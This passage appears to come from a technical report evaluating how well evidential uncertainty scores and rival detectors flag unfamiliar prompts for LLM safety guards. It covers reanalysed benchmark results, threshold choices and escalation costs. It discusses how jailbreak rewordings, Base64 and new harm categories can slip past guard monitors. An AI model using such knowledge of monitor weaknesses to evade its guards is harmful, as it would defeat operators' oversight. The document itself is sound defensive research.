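For their main detection test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and used ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA as the OOD data. With Llama 3 and vacuity as the score, IB-EDL had an AUROC of 0.948 on ARC-Easy, 0.926 on ARC-Challenge and 0.855 on CommonsenseQA. Using the highest class probability after ordinary fine-tuning as the score gave AUROCs of 0.581, 0.631 and 0.644. Both ARC sets contain school science questions and OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions, so AUROCs above 0.9 would be remarkable for such similar inputs.

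McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, reran the released code and wrote a separate implementation. The released code came close to the published scores, but the separate one did not. The difference came from K, the number of classes, which the released code set to four for OpenBookQA and five for both ARC sets, although 7,750 of the 7,787 ARC questions have exactly four answer options. McNamara traces the setting to the code for Laplace-LoRA and also found it in C-LoRA, a related method from 2025. K was correct for CommonsenseQA, which has five options, but its scores were still not comparable with those for OpenBookQA.

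A small example shows how much one option can matter. Suppose a model gives three familiar questions total concentrations of 10, 9.5 and 9, and gives three unfamiliar questions exactly the same totals:

| S | K/S with four options | K/S with five options |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 9.5 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

If the evaluator counts four options for both groups, the AUROC is 0.5. Counting five for the unfamiliar group only raises it to 1, because every unfamiliar question then scores above every familiar one, even though the model's outputs are the same. One of McNamara's two propositions covers the general case. If S stays fixed and the option count K changes only for the unfamiliar (OOD) group, each of that group's scores is multiplied by K_OOD / K_ID, which is 1.25 here. The effect on AUROC depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap.

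The other proposition covers extra classes that have no evidence and that the evaluator adds to both groups. Each one adds 1 to K and 1 to S. In the example, an S of 10 becomes 11 and its vacuity rises from 0.40 to 0.45, while an S of 9 becomes 10 and its vacuity rises from 0.44 to 0.50. For m extra classes, a vacuity of u becomes

u (K + m) / (K + m u)

which always increases with u. The inputs keep their order, so AUROC does not change at all.

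McNamara checked both propositions on the outputs of a standard evidential model. With ARC-Challenge as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.581 whenever both groups had the same number of classes K, for K from four to eight. Adding one empty class to the OOD group only raised the AUROC to 0.851, and adding four raised it to 0.926.

In the released code, the fifth class carried whatever evidence the model produced for the token "E", so S also changed, by an amount that varied between questions. The next table shows the AUROC of vacuity with Llama 3 and the released code, before and after McNamara matched K.

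| OOD data | Standard loss, five options | Standard loss, four | IB-EDL, five options | IB-EDL, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.941 | 0.597 |
| Mathematics | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

The ARC rows are the cleanest evidence because McNamara rescored the same questions. To match K for CommonsenseQA, McNamara had to remove every question whose answer was "E", so part of the change on CommonsenseQA may come from the different test set. Li and colleagues' code already scored the mathematics questions with four options, and McNamara added the five-option version only to show the size of the effect.

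Areas under the precision–recall curve fell even further. With familiar questions as the positive class, IB-EDL's score on ARC-Easy dropped from 0.943 to 0.238, compared with 0.174 for guessing.

Dividing an entropy score by its maximum, log K, does not reliably correct for the number of options, K. With the released code, IB-EDL's normalized entropy had an AUROC on ARC-Easy of 0.906 with five options and 0.595 with four. The division corrects for the larger range that an extra option gives the score, but not for the evidence assigned to that option instead of the others.

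### Whether the error favored evidential methods

The setting may distort comparisons between methods within each paper, although McNamara writes that it does not, since the code applied it to all of them. If the four real options have logits of (5, 0, 0, 0) and "E" has a logit of −5, the highest softmax probability is 0.98 with or without "E". Under the evidential conversion, "E" has a concentration of at least 1 however low its logit is, so including it lowers the highest probability from 0.54 to 0.50 and raises vacuity from 0.36 to 0.41. A spurious option can therefore raise an evidential model's uncertainty on unfamiliar questions while hardly affecting an ordinary model's.

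On ARC-Easy, the published AUROC for ordinary fine-tuning was 0.581, close to the corrected 0.596 for IB-EDL. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different training runs and McNamara did not rerun ordinary fine-tuning. Still, it gives little reason to think that evidential training improved detection on that dataset.

### What remains after the correction

With K matched, vacuity still detected mathematics questions well, but it barely distinguished the ARC science questions from those in OpenBookQA. McNamara suggests that, for a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, the ARC sets are near-OOD and the mathematics questions are far-OOD. The mismatch in K had hidden this difference. In the separate implementation, IB-EDL's AUROC with five options was 0.972 on ARC-Easy and 0.939 on mathematics, which made the science questions appear less familiar than the mathematics questions.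 With four options, it was 0.545 on ARC-Easy and 0.723 on mathematics.

Results were even worse for a second language model, Qwen3.5-9B. On ARC-Easy with K matched, the AUROC was 0.376 for the standard loss and 0.406 for IB-EDL, so the OOD questions usually looked more familiar than the OpenBookQA ones. A plausible reason is that ARC-Easy is easier. If vacuity mainly tracks how clear the answer is, easy questions from a new source will have lower vacuity than hard questions from the familiar source.

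Vacuity also added little to the ordinary highest probability. For the standard loss with K matched, the AUROC values of the two scores never differed by more than 0.01 in the Llama 3 tests. The loss itself explains why. It pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero, and if only one of four classes has any evidence, then

highest probability = 1 − 0.75 × vacuity

so both scores rank the inputs identically. With two classes, the factor is 0.5 instead of 0.75.

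IB-EDL does not have that penalty, and its two scores did differ, but vacuity performed worse. On mathematics, the highest probability had an AUROC of 0.914 against vacuity's 0.865 with the released code, 0.870 against 0.723 with the separate implementation, and 0.925 against 0.717 with Qwen. This could happen if hard questions produce moderate evidence for every option. Concentrations of (5, 5, 5, 5) have a vacuity of 0.20, lower than the 0.31 for (10, 1, 1, 1), even though the first output gives every answer the same probability.

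McNamara criticizes only comparisons of vacuity between inputs with different K, not the use of evidential training to improve calibration. The reruns reproduced IB-EDL's good calibration on OpenBookQA, with an ECE of 3.1% from the released code and 2.8% from the separate implementation. The effect of K on a fixed set of outputs is exact, but the corrected AUROC values are less certain because each comes from a single training run, and IB-EDL's result on mathematics differed by 0.142 between the two implementations. The experiments cover only two evidential methods and only multiple-choice questions.

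Half-precision numbers (float16) overflowed in the evidential loss and made training collapse, so McNamara used 32-bit numbers. The paper also notes that when inputs in a batch differ in length, code that reads logits at a fixed last position can read them at a padding token instead of the answer position. Padding on the left avoids this.

### Distilling a slow model into a fast one

In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) apply distillation to language models. They try two "teachers", both of which need many passes per input. One runs the same question through the same model with differently worded instructions and weights the answers. The other is Laplace-LoRA. They then fine-tune a "student", Mistral 7B with a Dirichlet output, to make the teacher's set of predictions as likely as possible. A second student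 has an ordinary softmax output and learns only the teacher's average prediction.

The tests used Amazon product reviews, SST2 (another sentiment dataset), YouTube comments and questions from Yahoo Answers. The Dirichlet student ran 11 to 36 times as fast as the teacher that used varied instructions, but the softmax student was just as fast. Neither student was consistently better calibrated. With the varied-instruction teacher, the Dirichlet student had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) on three of the four datasets. On YouTube comments, however, its ECE was 9.7%, compared with 1.5% for the softmax student. With Laplace-LoRA as the teacher, the softmax student had the lower ECE on three of the four datasets.

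To test out-of-distribution detection, Nemani and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews and used the other datasets as unfamiliar inputs. The table gives AUROC for the varied-instruction teacher and its students. The total score is the entropy of the mean prediction, the epistemic score is mutual information, and the aleatoric score is average entropy.

| OOD data | Model | Total | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
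|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Teacher | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| SST2 | Dirichlet student | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| SST2 | Softmax student | 0.45 | – | – |
| YouTube | Teacher | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| YouTube | Dirichlet student | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| YouTube | Softmax student | 0.92 | – | – |

The SST2 result is the most encouraging here for near-OOD inputs, since both datasets are about sentiment and have two classes. But the student cannot have learned this from its teacher, whose scores on SST2 were slightly worse than guessing. Nemani and colleagues attribute the improvement to side effects of early stopping and the Dirichlet output. Developers can't assume the same side effects would appear in another model.

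The epistemic score, which is supposed to indicate unfamiliar inputs, was no better than the aleatoric score on SST2 and worse on YouTube comments. The total score did as well as the epistemic score on SST2 and better on YouTube comments. With two classes, the total score ranks inputs the same way the highest probability does, so using the full second-order distribution did not improve detection here over using only its mean.

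On Yahoo Answers, the Dirichlet student's total score reached an AUROC of 1.00, but Yahoo has ten classes and Amazon has two. Entropy cannot exceed 0.69 with two classes, and the student's average entropy on Yahoo was 2.16. McNamara points out that such a gap may reflect the number of classes as well as unfamiliar text.

Another experiment, with Laplace-LoRA as the teacher, fixed S at five times the number of classes for every input, so S could not distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The student's ECE was 0.3% on SST2 and 1.8% on YouTube comments, compared with 1.9% and 2.1% when S could vary, though the fixed version was trained only once. On Amazon and Yahoo, letting S vary was better. A fine-tuned Dirichlet model can evidently be very well calibrated even when its S contains no information.

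### From answer options to safety labels

The results for modules added to frozen language models support the same conclusion. Chun and colleagues describe the benefits of their module as "largely empirical rather than theoretical". All these experiments used general question answering or text classification, so they are indirect evidence about safety classifiers.

The number of answer options, K, is always 2 in a guard that chooses between safe and unsafe. It matters more for a head over harm categories, especially if each operator supplies a different list. Suppose a prompt produces 20 units of total evidence under either of two operators' lists. With the first operator's five categories, S is 25 and vacuity is 0.20. With the second operator's twelve, S is 32 and vacuity is 0.38, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag the prompt only for the second operator. Each list would need its own threshold,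 or the developer could give every category a separate yes/no Dirichlet, which keeps K at 2 and lets a prompt belong to several categories.

Multiple-choice questions also differ from safety classification in that the letter "A" means something new in each question, so a model cannot learn what evidence for "A" generally looks like. "Unsafe" has a fairly stable meaning under a fixed policy, which makes a guard more like a sentiment classifier. The SST2 result may therefore be more relevant to guards than the ARC results, but it comes from one pair of datasets.

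Weak detection of near-OOD inputs is the more serious problem, since new harms often resemble old ones. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. The operator would then catch about 47% of the unfamiliar inputs at an AUROC of 0.865, as on the mathematics questions, and about 10% at an AUROC of 0.596, as on ARC-Easy.

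To test a guard directly, a developer could leave one kind of harm, such as requests about synthetic drugs, out of the safety data and keep the labels and prompt format the same for all inputs. The held-out set should include harmless questions on the same subject, and it should have about the same shares of clear and borderline cases as the familiar test set. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for a difference in familiarity, as may have happened with ARC-Easy. The developer should also fine-tune an ordinary guard on the same data and use its highest class probability as the measure of familiarity, to show whether the evidential loss improves detection.

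## Comparing concentration with other detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The highest class probability takes the least compute of the detectors that a concentration score has to outperform. Other detectors measure disagreement within an ensemble, or the distance between a new input and the training data. In two 2026 comparisons on images, these other detectors usually outperformed evidential classifiers.

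### How the rival detectors work

One minus the highest class probability requires only the label logits from a single pass through the guard, but it misses unfamiliar inputs on which the guard is confident.

An ensemble consists of several copies of the classifier, each trained from different random starting weights. If five copies give an Amharic prompt a p(unsafe) of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the mutual information is 0.18. If all five had given 0.5, the mutual information would be zero. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to guard models. It also tests perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text of a conversation poorly.

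Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's feature space. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) computes it from a guard's own features:

1. Average the features of all the input's tokens at the second-to-last layer, which gives one vector f.
2. From the training set, compute the average vector μ_c for each class c (safe and unsafe) and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around those averages.
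3. Compute the distance to each class, d_c = √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)).
4. Flag the input if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold.

The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 2 units gives a distance of 2 in the first feature and 20 in the second.

Averaging over tokens can hide a short unfamiliar passage. Twenty unfamiliar tokens in a prompt of 1,000 get only 2% of the weight. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that detectors for images are hard to transfer to text because text is sequential, and calls out-of-distribution detection for language underexplored.

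A nearest-neighbor detector stores the training examples as vectors and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th closest one. The vectors can come from a separate text-embedding model, so the method also works for a closed guard. However, an input that is unfamiliar to the embedding model may be familiar to the guard. *ReMaD* (2026) points out that comparing every input with stored samples can take a lot of computation when the dataset is large.

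Like Posterior Networks, distance methods are vulnerable to feature collapse. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that Mahalanobis distance detects anomalies using information that does not help with classification. A developer should therefore also try features from earlier layers, or from the model before fine-tuning on safety labels.

### Evidential networks against distances and ensembles

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared a new detector, GOEN, with eleven others on CIFAR-10. GOEN takes features from an early and a late layer, scales the vectors to length 1 and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. A small extra network combines this distance with the similarity to the nearest class average and the entropy of the prediction. Ray trained this network on familiar images, images of house numbers and random noise.

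The table gives AUROC for seven of the detectors. The CIFAR-100 images came from 50 classes with no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10.

| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Evidential network, vacuity | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| Highest class probability | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
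| Energy score | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| GOEN | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

Vacuity beat the highest class probability only on noise, the easiest test. Its weaker results on the other tests may partly reflect poor training, since the evidential network had an accuracy of 82.0%, against 87.1% for the ordinary network.

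GOEN's lead is hard to attribute to Mahalanobis distance. Its classifier was 93.1% accurate, while the plain Mahalanobis version used a network that was 87.1% accurate, and none of Ray's ablations removes the scaling or the extra network. GOEN also trained on two of the three kinds of OOD image, so the third, CIFAR-100, gives the fairest comparison. Ray writes that leaving house numbers out of training hurt detection, but the reported score on house numbers rose slightly, from 0.916 to 0.922. Training on them therefore probably does not explain the lead.

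The paper's title refers to a training term that pulls features towards their class average. Removing this term raised the average AUROC from 0.937 to 0.948 in a single run. With the term in place, five runs ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, so the gain could be due to chance.

The benchmark in *probly* is broader, with 23 methods and three runs of each. It includes ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and separates near-OOD from far-OOD images:

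| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Standard evidential network | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Natural Posterior Network | – | – | 0.256 | 0.220 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
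| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian to each class's features. The credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that an ensemble gives each class, and treats every prediction within those limits as possible.

The evidential methods did worse than the ordinary classifier in every column. A Posterior Network has to fit 1,000 densities on ImageNet but only two for a safe/unsafe guard, so its CIFAR-10 results are probably the better guide. The benchmark's advice is to use an ensemble for consistently good results, or DDU if running several networks takes too much compute.

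The choice of score can matter more than the choice of method. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the CIFAR-10 ensemble had an AUROC of 0.901 with mutual information and 0.799 with a score based on disagreement about the most likely class. The disagreement score is zero whenever all members pick the same label. If five guards all classified an Amharic prompt as "safe", the prompt would get the lowest possible score even if their probabilities ranged from 0.55 to 0.95.

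The benchmark also used each method's uncertainty to choose which CIFAR-10 images to label next. Accuracy averaged over the labelling rounds was 62.2% for the evidential network, 84.3% for the ensemble, and 79.4% for an ordinary classifier with randomly chosen images. Some of the gap may arise because evidential networks learn poorly from few labels. Still, the result gives an operator little reason to expect low concentration to pick out the prompts most worth labelling.

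### Trust The Typical

The closest published alternative for safety use is T3, introduced in *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, ICLR 2026). T3 learns only from acceptable prompts and treats any large departure from them as a potential threat. Ganguly and colleagues did not compare it with an evidential classifier.

T3 works as follows:

1. Three text-embedding models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn a prompt into a vector of length 1.
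2. Around every safe reference prompt, T3 draws a ball just large enough to hold its k nearest reference prompts. Around every new prompt, it draws a ball that holds the k nearest prompts in the same test batch.
3. For each embedding model, it computes four features. Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside any reference ball, and 0 otherwise. Density counts how many reference balls contain the prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts. Recall is the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's ball. Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference prompt.
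4. It fits a model to the twelve features of safe prompts, using either a mixture of bell-shaped distributions or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the data. New prompts that fit poorly get a high score.

The training data consisted of about 40,000 prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations: Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The paper's appendix lists a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf. This discrepancy matters because Ganguly and colleagues themselves describe the "safe" part of hh-rlhf as full of toxic content.

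The test sets cover toxic comments, direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, policy violations in particular fields, and several languages. The table compares the support-vector version of T3 with DuoGuard, a 0.5-billion-parameter guard model.

| Test set | AUROC, T3 | AUROC, DuoGuard | Published false-positive rate, T3 | Published false-positive rate, DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 0.827 | 2.0% | 75.2% |
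| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 0.879 | 17.2% | 67.4% |
| PolyGuard, human resources | 0.998 | 0.636 | 0.4% | 99.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 0.824 | 17.3% | 93.3% |
| WildGuardMix test set | 0.888 | 0.737 | 36.6% | 84.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 0.801 | 58.5% | 95.5% |
| OR-Bench (harmless but alarming prompts) | 0.934 | 0.931 | 25.2% | 43.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.853 | 87.6% | 80.6% |
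| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.842 | 87.6% | 78.1% |

Of these sets, T3 did best on the human-resources prompts and the offensive posts, and worst on BeaverTails and XSTest. On OR-Bench the two have almost the same AUROC, even though T3 was trained on 3,500 of that benchmark's safe prompts. Some of the paper's headline comparisons omit the strongest competing method. On one hate-speech set, the paper compares T3's rate of 3.5% with DuoGuard's 61.7%, but not with the 10.7% it reports for the Perspective API, a commercial moderation service.

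#### What the published rate measures

Ganguly and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. But their results fit the reverse definition, the share of harmful prompts that pass when 95% of safe ones pass. Several weak detectors have an F1 of exactly 0.8333 on the OR-Bench test, which has 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. A detector that calls every prompt safe gets that score if "safe" is the positive class. If "harmful" were the positive class, flagging every prompt would give 0.44.

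A second test, which used 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks that disguise harmful requests as study questions, supports the same conclusion. T3's published rate was 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 and does not match any whole number of prompts out of 250.

The 25.2% on OR-Bench therefore means T3 missed a quarter of the toxic prompts while flagging 5% of the safe ones. The other test sets probably follow the same convention. AUROC does not depend on which class counts as positive.

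#### Dependence on the test batch

Recall and coverage depend on what else is in the batch. Suppose prompts are points on a line, the safe reference prompts are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and k is 1. A harmful prompt at 10 arrives with a similar one at 10.1. The ball around the prompt at 10 has a radius of 0.1 and contains no reference prompts, so its recall and coverage are both 0. If the same prompt arrives with two safe ones at 1.5 and 3.5, its ball has a radius of 6.5 and contains the reference prompts at 4 and 5, so its recall is 0.4 and its coverage is 1. A test batch with many similar attacks could therefore make each one easier to detect than a lone attack in ordinary traffic.

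Batch size also affects the detector. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the expected recall of a safe prompt is k/n in a batch of n prompts. With k = 5, that is 0.0005 in a batch of 10,000 but 0.16 in a batch of 32, so an operator would need to keep the batch size fixed or refit the detector when it changes.

The published rate on four test sets was 21% to 35% without recall and coverage, compared with at most 1.6% for the full method. This experiment is not directly comparable with the main results, where the full method's rate on RealToxicityPrompts, one of the four sets, was 16.7%.

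#### Unfamiliar text and harmful text

In most of the tests, the safe and harmful prompts come from different datasets, so a detector can succeed by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. T3 had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in each of 14 languages on one multilingual set. The harmful prompts were translated or written in each language, while the safe ones came from OpenAssistant. A detector that flagged all Japanese text, even a request for a recipe, might do just as well. The human-resources result has the same weakness because the test included no harmless human-resources questions.

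When Ganguly and colleagues used preferred and rejected responses from hh-rlhf, which often differ by only a few words, every method they tried performed close to chance. They conclude that T3 works when safe and harmful content occupy separate regions of the embedding space.

Simpler distance measures on the same kind of embedding did much worse. On AdvBench, AUROC was 0.425 for nearest neighbors and 0.272 for Mahalanobis distance, so harmful requests usually looked more familiar than safe prompts. This may be because short, plainly worded harmful requests resemble ordinary instructions.

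T3 is also sensitive to its embedding models. On CivilComments, its AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.881 with a 4-billion-parameter embedding model and to 0.921 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The experiments used a single random seed. The paper also put some competing methods at a disadvantage by converting Llama Guard's labels to a few fixed scores, which left few possible thresholds. Using the logits instead raised the AUROC of the smallest Llama Guard 3 on one hate-speech dataset from 0.748 to 0.900.

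T3 was faster than Llama Guard, taking 69 milliseconds instead of 677 to check a batch of eight finished responses. When T3 checked responses during generation, it added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

T3 measures how much a prompt differs from safe prompts, while a concentration score is meant to indicate how familiar the prompt is to the guard. If a guard trained on many bomb-making requests of a common type, another request of that type should receive a high total concentration S. T3 should flag the same request because it is unlike the safe prompts. To use T3's features as a measure of familiarity, a developer would have to fit them to the guard's whole training set, including the unsafe prompts.

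### A fair test for a guard model

A fair comparison should change the detector and keep everything else the same:

1. Fine-tune every guard from the same language model on the same labelled prompts, changing only the output layer and the loss. Compute Mahalanobis distances from the ordinary guard's features.
2. Keep K at 2 for every input, since a mismatch in class counts can create an apparent gain. Fix one temperature before computing any scores.
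3. Choose one score per method, and all other settings, on a separate kind of unfamiliar input, such as program code, that does not appear in the final test.
4. Score each prompt on its own, or give every method the same realistic batches.
5. Repeat the training with at least five random seeds. The five ordinary guards can also serve as the ensemble.
6. Report the mean and range of AUROC for each kind of shift, along with each guard's accuracy on familiar prompts.

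Each kind of shift needs a control that differs from the unfamiliar prompts in as few other ways as possible. Both groups should contain harmful and harmless prompts in the same proportions:

| Shift | Unfamiliar prompts | Familiar control |
|---|---|---|
| New harm category | Prompts about a subject left out of the safety data | Equally difficult prompts about a subject in the data |
| Language | Familiar test prompts in Amharic, translated by people | The same prompts in English |
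| Format | Familiar test prompts in Base64 or inside an agent's log | The same prompts as plain text |
| Adversarial wording | Familiar test prompts rewritten with new jailbreak techniques | The same prompts before rewriting |

Harmless prompts need the jailbreak wording too, or the detector could score well by recognizing harm.

Averaging over the shifts can hide how a detector performs on the shift that matters most. In Ray's comparison, the evidential network scored higher than the ensemble on noise (0.937 versus 0.893) but lower on CIFAR-100 (0.795 versus 0.878). A guard developer should give more weight to the new harm category than to Base64, because a simple rule can catch Base64.

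The test sets also have to be large enough to detect differences between methods. With 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar prompts, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03. With 2,000 of each, the margin is about 0.014. Many of the differences between methods in the tables above are smaller than 0.03.

A second measurement should check whether the scores predict the guard's mistakes. If a multilingual guard classifies Amharic correctly, a detector that flags every Amharic prompt and no familiar ones has a perfect AUROC for unfamiliarity but only creates extra work. The developer can compute another AUROC within each shift, comparing the scores of prompts the guard got wrong with those of prompts it got right.

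The table summarizes what each detector would require and how it is most likely to fail on a guard.

| Detector | Cost | Data and access | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | One guard pass | Label logits | Confident verdicts on unfamiliar inputs |
| Ensemble of five guards | Five fine-tuning runs; five passes per input | The usual labelled data | All members make the same mistake |
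| Mahalanobis distance | One guard pass and a small matrix calculation | Hidden states for the training set | Features lack what makes the input unfamiliar |
| Nearest neighbor on text embeddings | One embedding pass and a search | Stored training examples; no access to the guard | Plainly worded new harms look familiar |
| T3 | Three embedding passes and a search | Safe prompts; test batches of a fixed size | Flags harmless text from new sources; misses harm in familiar wording |
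| Concentration, no OOD training data | New fine-tuning; one pass per input | The usual labelled data | High S on unfamiliar inputs; with the standard loss, low S on borderline ones |
| Concentration, with OOD training data | New fine-tuning on a larger set; one pass per input | Unlabelled examples of unfamiliar text | High S on inputs unlike those examples |

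## Setting the threshold and deciding what a flag does

AUROC summarizes a detector over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to pick one and decide what happens to flagged prompts. The detector flags a prompt when the prompt's total concentration S falls below the threshold. Once the operator sets the threshold, the guard's temperature has to stay fixed, because adjusting it can change how prompts rank by S.

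### Unfamiliar prompts and harmful prompts

The detector flags prompts that are unfamiliar to the guard, whether the guard labels them safe or unsafe. The table shows how the guard would label four prompts, and which ones the detector would flag, if both worked well.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Bread recipe in English: "safe", no flag | Common type of bomb-making request: "unsafe", no flag |
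| Unfamiliar | Bread recipe in Amharic: unreliable label, flag | Request for a drug under a new slang name: unreliable label, flag |

A filter that blocked only flagged prompts would block the Amharic recipe and allow the bomb-making request, so the score can only supplement the label. The operator follows the label when a prompt has no flag. A flag means that the label has little support from the training data, but it doesn't indicate which label is right.

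A harmful prompt is most dangerous when the guard labels it "safe" with a high S, because neither the label nor S will stop it. Changing the threshold won't help much if the guard gives ordinary safe prompts the same S.

### Most flags can be wrong

Suppose a guard receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. The table compares two detectors.

| | 95% caught, 5% false alarms | 40% caught, 0.1% false alarms |
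|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar prompts flagged | 950 | 400 |
| Familiar prompts flagged | 49,950 | 999 |
| All flags | 50,900 | 1,399 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.9% | 29% |
| Unfamiliar prompts missed | 50 | 600 |
| Review time at two minutes per flag | 1,697 hours | 47 hours |

The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that any prompt is unfamiliar, here 1 to 999, times the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 19 for the first detector and 400 for the second. It would have to be 999 for half of the flags to be right.

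The difference comes mostly from the threshold. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar prompts follow bell curves of equal width, the first detector has the higher AUROC, 0.990 against 0.978. With a stricter threshold that flagged 0.1% of familiar prompts, this detector would still catch 58% of the unfamiliar ones, and 37% of its flags would be right.

Few concentration scores separate inputs that well. Vacuity reached an AUROC of 0.865 on mathematics questions. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC would catch 63 of the 1,000 unfamiliar prompts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With an AUROC of 0.596, as on the ARC-Easy science questions, it would catch 3. In both cases it would also raise 999 false alarms.

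### Thresholds that fail on real traffic

An operator can only estimate the false-alarm rate from a sample of prompts, which may not resemble the traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how this mismatch affects jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals. It tested four such detectors, plus one based on perplexity, with four chat models and twelve families of attack. These detectors look for attacks instead of unfamiliar inputs, but they need a threshold for the same reason.

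Each threshold was first set to allow 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, had a false-alarm rate between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model had false-alarm rates above 5%. The small size of the Dolly sample does not explain the excess, since setting the threshold on 200 real prompts instead gave MTK a lower false-alarm rate.

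Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but let many more attacks through. With Llama 2 as the chat model, MTK's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. When false alarms were limited to 1%, no detector that used internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average with any chat model, although the best average AUROC was 0.962. If 1,000 of a million prompts were attacks, a detector with a 41.6% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 10,400 prompts, of which about 4% would be attacks.

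An average can also hide a nearly complete failure. With Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% false-alarm budget. With Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of the same family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Nearly all the attacks in that family scored just short of the threshold, which AUROC does not show.

MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, and its detection rates also depend on which references are used. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of them with examples resembling the missed family, detection of that family with Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%. Average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7% with Llama 3 and from 47.2% to 9.5% with Mistral. A developer who adds one kind of unfamiliar text to a Prior Network's OOD training set should check whether detection of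 other kinds falls.

### Block, ask or escalate

The right threshold also depends on what a flag triggers. For example, when the guard has labelled a flagged prompt "safe", answering it might cost $10 if it is harmful, and refusing it might cost $2 if it is harmless. These costs and the success rates below are made up.

| Action | Assumption | Cost per flag if 2% are harmful | Cost per flag if 30% are harmful |
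|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the label | Every harmful prompt gets through | $0.20 | $3.00 |
| Block | Every harmless prompt is refused | $1.96 | $1.40 |
| Ask the user for context | $0.10 per question; stops a quarter of the harmful prompts | $0.25 | $2.35 |
| Send to a stronger model | $0.02 per prompt; stops half of them | $0.12 | $1.52 |
| Send to a person | $1 per prompt; always right | $1.00 | $1.00 |

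When few flagged prompts are harmful, sending them to a stronger model is the only action with a lower expected loss than ignoring the flag. When many are harmful, human review has the lowest expected loss, and even blocking the prompts is better than sending them to the stronger model. An operator can combine the actions by sending every flagged prompt to a stronger model and only the unresolved ones to a person.

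How often each response to a flag succeeds also depends on the prompt. Someone with harmful intentions may lie when asked for context, and a stronger model or a reviewer can help with an Amharic prompt only if it or they are better at Amharic than the guard.

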